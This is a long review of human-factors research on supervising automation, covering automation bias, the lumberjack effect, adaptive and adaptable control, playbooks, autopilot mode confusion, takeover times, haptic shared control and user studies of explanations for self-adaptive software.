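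A NASA lecture on why people fail to cope with automation failures distinguishes noticing that something is wrong from understanding what is wrong, and the two problems need different remedies. Suppose the automatic routine in DCAS attaches 30 devices to a node that later fails, and DCAS stops reading them. An alarm will ensure that the operator notices the loss but will not show its cause, so an operator who has not followed the recent changes will have to reconstruct them.

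Many drivers of partly automated cars have a similar job, watching the road while the car steers and controls its speed. According to Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, some studies found that partial automation led to an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found that workload was similar to that of manual driving. Some studies also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on.

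Experiments that last an hour or two can measure awareness and attention, but they provide little evidence on Bainbridge's claim that skills fade. To test that claim, researchers would need to assess the same people before and after months of supervising. Her proposed remedy is simple enough to use in the meantime. Operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. A DCAS operator could scale out by hand once a week, and would also learn which devices the automatic routine had attached to new nodes.

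### Does more automation make failures worse?

If automation improves routine work but makes its own failures harder to handle, more automation might increase both effects. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, after the saying "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and two others, which combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work within a stage of the task or extends to later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the situation.

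The experiments used very different tasks and rarely reported the size of their effects, so the researchers worked with rankings. For each experiment they ranked the versions by degree of automation and again by how well people performed, counting two versions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which compares the two rankings pair by pair:

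τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs, with a correction for ties.

If performance after a failure gets worse with every increase in automation, τ is −1. If there are three versions and only the most automated one is worse, τ is −0.82. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation | Probability of so strong a result by chance |
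|---|---|---|---|
| Performance in routine work | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |

All four results match the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but the benefit in routine work is much better established than the costs. The probabilities come from one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would double them, and only the routine benefit would then meet the usual threshold of 0.05. Individual experiments also gave conflicting results. In two experiments in the meta-analysis, awareness rose with automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports one of them, which used a dynamic control task and found that participants' workload rose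 too.

Rankings also do not show the size of an effect, since a two-second delay counts the same as a two-minute delay if both are statistically significant. An engineer can therefore use the meta-analysis to anticipate a trade-off, but would need to test the actual system to measure its size.

The most useful finding for designers is that people seem to become much more vulnerable to failures when automation goes from analysing information to selecting actions for them. Six of the experiments compared these two kinds of automation. The average τ was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, but only two of the six contributed a figure for performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is based on very little data. The effect is still plausible, because people tend to remember better what they have worked out for themselves.

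In a self-adaptive system, that boundary lies between the analyse and plan steps. An approval screen comes after it, because the software has already selected a change by the time the operator sees the screen. If operators may have to take over, engineers could have the DCAS display show the waiting devices and the load on each node, and reveal the proposed allocation only after the operator has chosen one. This would take longer, so it might be best to do it for only a sample of changes.

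The meta-analysis also casts doubt on the common advice to choose a medium level of automation, because it found no level below which people gain the benefits without any of the drawbacks. The best choice therefore depends on how often the automation fails and how much harm a slow recovery would do.

### The dispute over complex plants

Most of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and only three used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the lumberjack effect with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews of three people ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with a computerised procedure system at one of three degrees of automation. During each scenario, a valve failed to close.

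Awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction. The expected effects on workload and on handling the failure did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections:

1. The valve failed, while the procedure system continued to work. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when the automation itself fails.
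2. The measure of awareness asked crews which plant parameters were important. People can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
3. The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, and the researchers gave these ratings little weight.
4. Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference in how they handled the failure.
5. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

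A rough calculation supports the objection about sample size. If greater automation delayed crews by 60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 60 seconds between crews, an ordinary paired comparison of eight crews would detect the delay about two times in three. If the average delay were 30 seconds with the same variation, the comparison would detect it less than one time in four. The lack of a significant effect is therefore weak evidence that there was no effect.

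Sample size does not explain why awareness rose, however, since that result was significant in the opposite direction. The measure of awareness is open to doubt because crews answered its questions at the end of a scenario. By then they may already have worked out what had happened, so their answers might not reflect what they knew when the valve stuck. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that no measure of awareness is well enough validated for process control. That is a reasonable defence of trying a new measure, but it also limits what can be concluded from the results.

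The objection about the valve is less decisive than it seems. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that researchers have often defined automation failure too narrowly, and reviews three aviation events that do not fit that definition. Automation can, for example, work exactly as designed on false data from a broken sensor. Supervisors of self-adaptive systems face both kinds of problem, since a DCAS node can fail while the managing system responds correctly, or the managing system can make a bad change to healthy nodes. Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment is informative about the first case, where a good automatic aid may well help, but provides little evidence about the second.

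An experiment on railway signalling, another realistic setting, produced similar evidence. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues found that workload fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted periods. Performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. They saw a strong case for automation, although they thought a middle level might bring much of the benefit with less cost and complexity. Here too, a disruption to the service is different from a failure of the automation.

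The two sides also disagree about how useful theory is. In an exchange with another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. They would rather study such systems directly and draw design principles from the results than deduce how people will perform from laboratory data. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argued that simplifying the trade-off model in some ways and elaborating it in others could answer some of the doubts about its usefulness in design.

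On balance, the trade-off is a reasonable default assumption for people doing simple tasks with automation that can fail. It is unclear whether it holds for experienced crews. Experts may compensate by checking more or by keeping better track of the plant's state, but the operators' own reports of out-of-the-loop problems are a reason not to assume this. An experiment could settle the question by using many more crews, having the procedure system give wrong advice without warning, and measuring awareness just before it did so.

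### Automation bias

Complacency concerns how people monitor automation, while automation bias concerns how they use its advice. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the automation gave no warning. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, sometimes despite better evidence on the screen. For example, a DCAS operator might overlook an overloaded node because the software raised no alert, or approve an allocation that sends devices to a node already shown as full.

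*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reviews the research on complacency and automation bias and concludes that attention plays a central role in each. Both affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Telling operators to check each recommendation carefully is therefore unlikely to be enough.

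The review also found that automation bias can affect teams, which matters because organisations often add a second reviewer after a mistake. If two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of bad changes and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss 9 per cent. If both tend to accept whatever the software recommends, they may miss nearly 30 per cent. A second reviewer should therefore be more useful if they have not seen the recommendation.

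Several measures appear to help, though none removes the problem:

- **Experience of failure.** Trainees who encounter failures of the automation, instead of only hearing about them, tend to check it more afterwards.
- **Displays that explain the automation.** Reviews have found that information about a system's goals, reasoning and uncertainty can improve awareness and recovery. Jamieson and Skraaning, among others, think that enthusiasm for such displays has outrun the evidence.
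- **Fewer competing tasks.** In the flight simulation, people detected failures well when they had nothing else to do. Even a short period reserved for reviewing changes might therefore be better than reviewing them between other jobs.
- **Automatic alarms.** Bainbridge recommended these for any rare event that someone has to notice quickly, but warned that a mass of flashing lights would confuse people.

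Similar problems can arise when people review the decisions of AI systems. A reviewer who sees a recommendation together with the evidence, has many cases to get through and seldom finds a mistake is in much the same position as the users of older decision aids. But many older aids followed rules that a user could learn. If reviewers cannot tell how a system reached its recommendations, they will find it harder to know which ones to doubt.

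### Applying the results to systems that change themselves

Most of these experiments used automation whose logic stayed the same. Even in the flight simulation with variable reliability, the routine's reliability alternated on a fixed schedule and its task did not change. Applying the findings to systems that modify themselves is therefore an inference, stronger for some findings than for others.

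The findings about attention probably carry over best to self-modifying systems. A person with other work to do will have less attention for any automatic system, whether or not it can change itself. The effect of self-modification on complacency is less clear. Varying reliability kept participants alert, so a system whose performance goes up and down might do the same, but only if its operator notices the variation. If a managing system improved for six months and then learned something harmful, its operator would by then have had good reason to stop checking it.

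Recovery is likely to be harder for the operator of a self-adaptive system than it was for Endsley and Kiris's participants. They lost track of the situation, but what they knew about the task was still true when they took over. The operator may also have lost track of the rules the system uses to make decisions. Bainbridge advised that if people have to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods and work at a speed that people can follow, even if that is somewhat less efficient. A system that changes its methods can meet this requirement when it enters service and violate it later.

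Field experience may also be worth less when a system modifies itself. Failures in laboratory experiments usually occur at random, whereas operators at work can learn when a system tends to fail and watch more closely at those times. After the system changes, they may still be watching for the old failures. Experts could be at a particular disadvantage because they have the most knowledge that can go out of date, but only an experiment could show whether they are.

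Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects until they are beyond control. In a self-adaptive system such as DCAS, a network fault might make more and more devices slow to respond. The managing system would lower their priority, which would keep the number of requests per second on target. The service would look healthy to the operator while it collected fewer and fewer readings from those devices. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems also monitor for unusual changes and fail obviously. DCAS could, for example, raise an alarm when the managing system has lowered the priority of more than a certain number of devices within a day.

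Training is difficult for a similar reason. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has anticipated, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of specific responses. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Her advice suits self-modifying systems because even a complete set of procedures may have been written for a version that is no longer running.

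Researchers could test much of this by slightly changing the usual experiment. Participants would learn to supervise an automatic system, which would then change its own decision rules. One group would receive a notice of the change, a second would receive the notice and practise with the new rules, and a third would receive neither. If the system later failed, researchers could compare how well each group detected the failure and recovered from it. This would show how much outdated knowledge impairs supervision and whether a notice is enough to correct the problem.

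## Experiments on moving and blending control between person and machine

In most of the experiments above, people kept the same role until something failed. Control can also shift during normal work. The person and machine can take turns or control the system at the same time. Taking turns works only if the person always knows who has control. Simultaneous control avoids handovers, but the person and machine may work against each other.

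### Who decides when control moves

In adaptive automation the machine decides when control moves, and in adaptable automation the person does. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe this choice as a trade-off. A machine that reallocates tasks by itself may be hard to predict, while a person who reallocates them takes on extra work, often when already busy.

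An adaptive system needs a trigger, which can be an event in the task, the operator's measured performance, a physiological signal such as heart rate, or a model's prediction that the operator will struggle. Event triggers cover only what the designers foresaw and do not reflect how the operator is coping. Performance measures may take from tens of seconds to many minutes to reveal a problem. Physiological signals are faster but noisy. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, still considered it infeasible to turn them into usable commands, so they calculated workload from the tasks instead.

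*EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) cites evidence that people tend to be overconfident and inaccurate about their own performance and workload. An operator with full control over the automation may therefore switch it on too late.

The timing of automation can affect an operator's workload. In 1997, Hilburn and colleagues gave military air traffic controllers a program that advised on descent paths. Measurements of the controllers' pupils and heart rhythms indicated a lower workload when the program came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always available or came on only in light traffic.

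### Giving a task back to keep people watching

Most adaptive systems take work away from people who have too much. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether giving people more work could remedy the complacency described earlier. In three 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked after the engines. They also had to catch the routine's failures.

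Midway through the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes, then returned it to the automated routine. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did this. The task stayed automated throughout for the control groups.

All the groups caught few failures in their first 40 minutes with the automation. The two groups that then did ten minutes of manual work detected significantly more afterward. Since a fixed schedule and a performance trigger both helped, doing the task by hand probably mattered more than the timing. A schedule is also easier for engineers to build and predict than a trigger. However, at most 40 minutes of the experiment remained after the manual period, so it cannot show how often people would need to repeat the manual work on the job.

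After a change to the managing system's decision rules, regular practice at scaling out DCAS by hand would not show the operator how the system now chooses between nodes. The operator would also need to compare a few of the system's plans with their own.

Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, varied how much the automation did and how long it was in use. Participants carried out a changing control task while monitoring a second display. The automation operated at a low, intermediate or high level for 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the time, and participants did the control task manually for the rest.

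The level of automation had the most influence on awareness and performance in the main task. Low-level automation gave the best performance. Intermediate levels gave better awareness, but this did not improve performance or reduce workload. The length of the automated periods mainly affected the second task, which people monitored better when the main task was automated for longer.

The level and schedule of automation also interacted. Low-level automation gave the best performance overall, but not when it was in control for the longest periods. The best level and the best schedule found in separate tests may therefore not be the best combination.

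### Machine-initiated and person-initiated changes compared

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report an experiment in which people supervised an unmanned aircraft and a ground vehicle while watching a map for changes. In one condition, software took over identifying targets at a fixed point in the mission. In the adaptive condition, it did so only if the person was noticing fewer than half of the changes on the map. After that point, people noticed more changes in both conditions than when they worked entirely by hand, and they noticed the most in the adaptive condition.

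Any change in the automation might refresh people's attention, whatever triggers it. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* by changing the level of automation according to performance for one group and according to elapsed time for another. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups, although the performance trigger produced significantly more changes. They recommended a follow-up that would pair participants and use one person's performance to time the changes for both.

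Adaptive systems can also create work. *SAHRTA* (2020) describes a system that reallocated tasks according to estimates of a person's workload. The system gave participants an extra tracking task when they had too little to do, which raised their workload as intended, but its sound alerts also gave them more to listen to.

Unlike the experiments above, *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control* (Hardin and Goodrich, 2009) let people choose when the automation changed. Participants supervised 200 simulated robots searching for five missing people, and judged whether objects the robots found belonged to those people. Either only the robots could change their search pattern, only the supervisor could, or both could.

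In the first experiment, with 12 participants, the control arrangement did not significantly affect how many missing people they found. A second experiment, with 18 participants, used slower robots with weaker sensors, so human guidance mattered more. Hardin and Goodrich conclude that joint control gave the best overall performance, partly because the robots could keep searching while waiting for a person. But when the robots had sole control, the supervisor could not direct them to a promising area. The comparison therefore combines the benefit of choosing when to intervene with that of human knowledge about where to search.

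Vogl and colleagues more recently compared voluntary and forced changes in automation in an experiment with twenty-four Army aviators, who handled four simultaneous tasks modelled on cockpit work. The software selected a task to automate when the calculated workload was too high, and a task to return to the aviator when the workload was too low. In the voluntary version, a switch changed colour to suggest the change, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In the forced version, the software made the change and the aviator could not reverse it. In half the sessions, a panel displayed the calculated workload and the thresholds for a change.

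The researchers froze the simulation at intervals and asked about the pilots' awareness. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Awareness of | Forced, no panel | Forced, with panel | Voluntary, no panel | Voluntary, with panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current readings | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| What the situation meant | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| What would happen next | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

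The clearest result is in the middle row, where voluntary changes led to much better understanding. To test understanding, pilots were asked, among other things, which tasks had recently been automated, which is easy to answer if they operated the switch themselves. The result may therefore be weak evidence of better understanding in general, but an overseer does need to know what the software has taken over. However, voluntary changes left pilots less aware of current readings. Workload did not clearly differ between the two versions.

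Vogl and colleagues recommend asking for consent and leaving the panel off by default. The recommendation on consent is better supported. They write that aviators anticipated events better without the panel, but the averages in the bottom row show the opposite. Aviators also spent less time looking at automated tasks after voluntary changes, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as a sign of trust. But the automation was set to perform at only about 80 per cent on most tasks, so looking less could equally have been complacency.

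From a larger body of work, Johnson (2025) concludes in *Teaming with Technology* that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance and safety. Operators are more likely to keep trusting it when they can see the changes and quickly override them. However, Johnson says Kaber and Endsley's experiment showed better performance with intermediate and adaptive automation than with either extreme, which is more favourable than their own summary supports.

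Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that letting operators choose how much information to see did not make their use of automation more accurate than a fixed setting did.

When time allows, it seems sensible for a self-adaptive system to propose a change in control and wait for consent by default. If nobody can respond in time, the system may have to act first. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo similarly suggest that early designs should ask permission or allow a veto, while specific safety responses could go ahead without either.

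### The playbook

Miller and Parasuraman proposed the playbook to reduce the work that adaptable automation creates. The name comes from team sports, where a captain can call a rehearsed move by name and each player knows what to do. In software, a *play* is a named plan with a goal and a breakdown into smaller tasks. Because the person and the software share this breakdown, the person can call a play and leave the details to the software, or specify some of them. Specifying details takes more effort but makes the result more predictable.

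DCAS could have a play called "empty a node", for use before maintenance:

1. The operator calls the play for node 4.
2. The software drafts a plan that assigns each of the node's devices to another node.
3. The operator accepts the plan or adds a restriction, such as keeping all the wind-tower devices together or not starting a new node.
4. The software revises the plan, or reports that no plan can meet the restriction.
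5. The operator starts the play and can halt it between moves.

In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple playbook in three experiments. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. In the first experiment, the playbook increased the success rate and shortened missions when the opponents switched unpredictably between attack and defence. In the second, participants did best when they could use both plays and direct manual control, although they reported a slightly higher workload.

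The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract the instructions could be and whether a play could apply to several robots at once. Flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight. Participants with eight robots probably had too little time to choose how to instruct each one.

ZME Science reports on a much larger trial, in which one person commanded 100 robots by issuing tactics. The commander completed the missions, though their estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold. The overload often came from creating new tactics or reassigning tasks rather than from the number of robots. Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes one mission segment in which the longest overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds. Operators should therefore write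 and rehearse as many tactics as they can during quiet periods.

When a system modifies itself, a play can keep its name while the routines behind it change, a problem these trials did not test. For example, "Empty a node" might move devices one at a time before an update and all at once afterward. The software could show a preview whenever a play's steps have changed since the operator last used it. Engineers could also put the definitions of plays in the protected core, so that the managing system could fill in details but not change what a play is allowed to do.

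### Mode confusion

An aircraft autopilot has many modes, each with its own rules for controlling the aircraft. One mode may hold a chosen rate of climb, for example, and another a chosen altitude. Pilots select some modes, but the autopilot also changes mode by itself, such as when the aircraft approaches its target altitude. Mode confusion occurs when the crew believe the autopilot is in a different mode from the one it is in. They may then give a command that has an unexpected effect or fail to step in.

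Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied this problem in surveys and simulators. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), they argued that automatic mode changes had made it harder to avoid an old kind of error, losing track of which mode a device is in. People can track a simple device's mode by remembering what they last selected. When the device can also change mode because of its surroundings or an internal limit, they have to monitor it continually.

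In a simulator session that Everett Palmer of NASA reported in 1995, a crew were climbing to 5,000 feet with the autopilot set to level off there. Near that altitude, the autopilot switched to its levelling-off mode. A moment later the captain adjusted the rate of climb, unaware that this would now cancel the level-off, and the aircraft levelled off about 500 feet too high. The same adjustment a few seconds earlier would have done no harm.

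Sarter and Woods (2000) ran a full-mission simulation with pilots of the Airbus A320, which had some of the most autonomous flight automation of its time. Pilots still made mode errors and were surprised by the automation. They also seemed to have more opportunities than with less advanced automation to respond late, or not at all, when the automation did something it should not have.

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots during a demanding simulated flight. The pilots paid much more attention to basic information such as speed and altitude than to the display of the current mode, and they often failed to notice automatic mode changes. Sometimes they saw the new mode but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. Operators could also miss or misunderstand a notice that a managing system has changed its rules. The notice should therefore state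 the practical consequence, such as "new devices may now be moved between nodes without approval", and the operator should have to confirm it if the consequence is serious.

These studies are the closest laboratory and simulator evidence on systems that reconfigure themselves, because the automation changes its own behaviour during normal operation while the crew's understanding of it stays the same. They test whether people notice and understand a legitimate change, whereas the out-of-the-loop experiments mostly tested whether people could recover from a failure. They apply most closely to parameter adaptation and to switching between known arrangements.

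The comparison with autopilots is weaker for deeper changes, because an autopilot has a fixed set of modes that designers document and pilots train on, while a managing system that learns may acquire behaviour that no manual describes. Trained pilots had difficulty even with known modes in the simulator, which suggests that operators of such systems would do worse. The researchers designed the flights to be challenging, so the results are not error rates for routine service. Mode confusion is much rarer there, though it has contributed to aircraft accidents.

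Engineers can look for some of these problems before people encounter them. *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (Rushby, 2002) modelled an autopilot and a pilot's simplified understanding of it. A model checker then searched for sequences of events after which the two models no longer matched, and found one like the failed level-off in Palmer's report. An engineer could repeat such a check after every change to a managing system's rules. The model of the operator's understanding would have to come from operators, though, because designers may also be wrong about what operators believe.

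### How long people need to take over

Researchers have measured handovers most thoroughly in automated driving. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. The mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the means for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a device such as a phone or doing another task that required them to look away from the road. They also took longer if they had not yet experienced a takeover in the experiment, or if the request to take over was only visual or there was none. They responded faster to sounds and vibrations. They also responded faster in urgent situations, so a short takeover time can mean that the driver had no choice.

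The average time drivers take to resume control is a poor basis for setting a deadline. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 drivers who were asked to resume control when there was no emergency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A system that allowed ten seconds would have acted before the slowest drivers were ready, although most would have been ready in time.

Drivers also need time to regain full control after they take back the wheel. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after automation handed the car back. Drivers regained control better when handovers came at regular intervals than when they were triggered by the driver looking away from the road for too long, which again suggests that predictability can matter more than a sophisticated trigger.

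These figures do not transfer directly to software operations. A driver taking over already knows how a steering wheel works and can see the road, while a DCAS operator may first have to find out which node serves which devices. Engineers should measure how long operators need to make a sound decision when they are interrupted at other work without warning. They should then base the deadline on the slow responses, and repeat the measurement after any change that affects what operators need to know.

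### Haptic shared control

Person and machine can also act together continuously, which avoids handovers. In haptic shared control, both apply force to the same control, and each responds to the other's force. A driver might feel the steering wheel turn gently towards the centre of the lane, and can follow or resist it. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2012), in *Haptic Shared Control*, argue that this suits two common guidelines for automation, that people should stay in continuous contact with it and that they should keep final authority.

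A simple formula describes how two inputs combine:

*u* = α × *u*(person) + (1 − α) × *u*(machine),

where *u* is the resulting command and α is the person's share of control, from 0 to 1. Suppose a driver steers 12 degrees to the left, the automatic controller's target is 4 degrees to the left, and α is 0.75. The wheel turns 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4 = 10 degrees to the left.

In software that blends two commands, the designer sets α or writes a rule for it. With haptic control, it depends on how firmly each side holds the wheel. If both act like springs and the wheel's own resistance is small, then

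α = *K*(person) ÷ (*K*(person) + *K*(machine)),

where *K* is the stiffness, or the torque for each degree of disagreement. A driver with a stiffness of 0.6 newton-metres per degree and a controller with 0.2 give the 0.75 in the example. If the driver relaxes to 0.2, α falls to 0.5 and the wheel moves to 8 degrees. The driver can therefore take more control or give some up without pressing a button, as long as the motor is weak enough to overpower.

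Mulder, Abbink and Boer (2012) tested haptic shared control of steering with 42 drivers in a simulator. Compared with driving by hand, it reduced the largest deviation from the intended path in curves by 11 per cent and steering activity by about 15 per cent. It was less accurate than full automation, which reduced the deviation by 35 per cent, but it kept the driver involved rather than only supervising. Abbink, Mulder and Boer found ample evidence for short-term benefits like these but little about long-term effects on trust, dependence or skill.

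### When person and machine aim at different things

Averaging works badly when two good plans are incompatible. If a driver steers 10 degrees left to avoid an obstacle, the controller steers 10 degrees right, and α is 0.5, the car drives straight into the obstacle. With the same stiffness of 0.2 on both sides, the driver would at least feel a resisting torque of 2 newton-metres and could push harder. Someone steering a robot with an ordinary joystick would feel nothing and might conclude that the robot was not responding.

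Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015) compared continuous steering support with support that came on only when the car was more than half a metre from the centre of the lane. Both prevented large errors. Continuous support kept the 32 drivers closer to the centre, and they were more satisfied with it, but their steering forces varied more, which the researchers took as a sign of conflict with the controller. When the support was switched off without warning, drivers who had used the continuous version briefly steered worse, while those who had used the other version did not.

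Designers can vary the machine's share of control with the situation. In *A Policy-blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) studied people operating a robot arm whose software predicted what they were reaching for. The results suggested that the amount of help should depend on the robot's confidence in its prediction and on the individual user. A confident but wrong prediction would still pull the arm towards the wrong object.

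If a steering controller modifies itself, the driver may feel a new force in a familiar curve and be unable to tell whether the controller has detected a hazard, changed its target or developed a fault. Engineers could set a torque limit outside the adapting software, so that no update could make the motor too strong for the driver to resist. They could also introduce changes to its stiffness gradually.

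Blending is of limited use in systems like DCAS because many of their changes have no meaningful halfway point. If an operator wants to read a device 60 times an hour and the managing system selects 20, the rate could be set to 40. But if the operator wants the device on node 3 and the managing system selects node 7, the two choices can't be averaged, so one must override the other.

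## User studies and surveys on self-adaptive software

An operator needs to know why a managing system made a choice before overriding it. The reason is hard to find when the system learns by trial and error during operation, which is called online reinforcement learning. *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2023) tested how well software engineers understand such a system with the help of a dashboard.

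### Explaining a system that learns while it runs

When a self-adaptive system uses a single learned policy for both the analyse and plan steps, it produces no separate diagnosis for people to check. Newer versions store the policy in a neural network, which people cannot read directly. Engineers still write the reward function, the formula that scores each result, and a mistake in it can teach the system to pursue the wrong goal.

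The study used a simulated website that balances user satisfaction, revenue and running costs. The site can add or remove servers or adjust a "dimmer" that controls how much optional content it shows. The explanation method, XRL-DINE, trains a separate learner for each goal. Each learner scores every possible action, and the system takes the action with the highest total. To make the scores easier to compare, the dashboard subtracts each learner's lowest score from all its scores. It also flags decisions where the system was uncertain, so engineers don't have to inspect every one.

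The numbers below are invented, but they follow the pattern of an example that Metzger and colleagues analyse.

| Goal | Add a server | No change | Remove a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Revenue | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Running costs | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| **Total** | **12** | **15** | **7** |

The system makes no change. User satisfaction contributes most to that choice, but running costs decide it. Without them, adding a server would score 12 and making no change would score 11. An engineer who thinks the site should add a server can therefore examine how the reward function treats running costs.

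Fifty-four people used the dashboard to answer eight single-choice questions about why the system had acted as it did and which goals it was pursuing. They did not see the reward function. On average they answered 76 per cent correctly and took a little over a minute per question. The three questions that took longest also had the lowest rates of correct answers, at 61 to 65 per cent.

Only 22 of the 54 participants correctly answered the earlier control questions, which checked whether they understood the website and the dashboard. Another 23 people did not complete the questionnaire, and they may have found it harder than those who did. Most participants were students or researchers, and only 11 per cent worked in industry.

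The study had no control group. Metzger and colleagues argued that people without the dashboard could only guess, so the comparison would be unfair. But a control group would have shown how well people could score by guessing and using general knowledge of websites. Guessing alone would give 25 per cent, since each question had four options. Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2024) added a control group in the journal version, which has the same title. They divided 73 engineers into groups with and without the dashboard, and also asked how confident participants were in their answers. Confidence matters for oversight because an engineer who is confident in a wrong answer may change a reward function that was working, instead of asking for help as an unsure engineer might.

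### Do "what if" explanations help?

XRL-DINE also includes counterfactual explanations, which describe how a situation would have to differ for the system to choose another action. *ACTER* (2024) tested this kind of explanation on a simulated driving agent, which is not a self-adaptive system in the sense used here. Participants saw examples of car crashes with explanations and answered nine questions about what had gone wrong and how to correct it. The explanations did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures, even though counterfactuals resemble the way people explain things to each other. Participants had to follow a long chain of events, as operators of self-adaptive systems often do.

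Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, cite earlier user studies in which counterfactuals improved understanding. They evaluated their own software with computed measures on a simulated bike-sharing service, where a learned policy moves bicycles between five stations. Three of the four methods averaged 35 to 191 seconds per explanation. The slowest would take more than half of the five minutes a DCAS operator has to approve a new node. The fourth took less than a millisecond after many hours of training, but 18 per cent of its explanations described impossible situations, such as a station holding more bicycles than it has room for. Computed measures can rule out methods that are too slow or produce unrealistic explanations, but they cannot show whether the explanations would help an operator make a better decision.

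### The Kassel studies: when should an application ask?

Researchers at the University of Kassel in Germany studied everyday users of adaptive applications rather than engineers. In *The User in the Loop* (2014), Evers, Kniewel and colleagues argue that such applications do not succeed if their behaviour conflicts with users' habits and intentions. Their example was Meet-U, a phone application that helps people organise and attend events, for instance by starting navigation when it is time to leave or muting the phone during a concert.

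In *Challenging the Need for Transparency, Controllability, and Consistency in Usable Adaptation Design* (2013), Kniewel, Evers and colleagues designed four ways for Meet-U to make a change. It could act silently, act and then offer an undo button, give ten seconds' notice with a cancel button, or ask for approval. The last three correspond to levels 7, 6 and 5 on the automation scale.

Ten people ranked the four designs for each of five adaptations. A design earned four points for each first place and one point for each last place, so it could score at most 40 per adaptation.

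| Adaptation | Silent | Undo | Countdown | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start navigation to the event | 12 | 21 | 29 | 38 |
| Move directions to the car's display | 21 | 26 | 25 | 28 |
| Switch to an indoor map | 26 | 27 | 26 | 21 |
| Connect to a service at the event | 18 | 28 | 28 | 26 |
| Mute the phone | 22 | 26 | 22 | 30 |

Participants clearly wanted the application to ask before it started navigation. For the indoor map, asking for approval scored lowest, perhaps because people who are already looking for a room don't want another question. Kniewel and colleagues conclude that an application should not handle all its adaptations the same way, although general design guidelines recommend consistency.

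People disagreed sharply about muting the phone, though the scores don't make this obvious. Four people ranked the silent version first, which accounts for 16 of its 22 points, so the other six must all have ranked it last. A designer who chose approval because it had the highest average score would annoy the four who preferred the silent version, so a setting that each user can change seems better.

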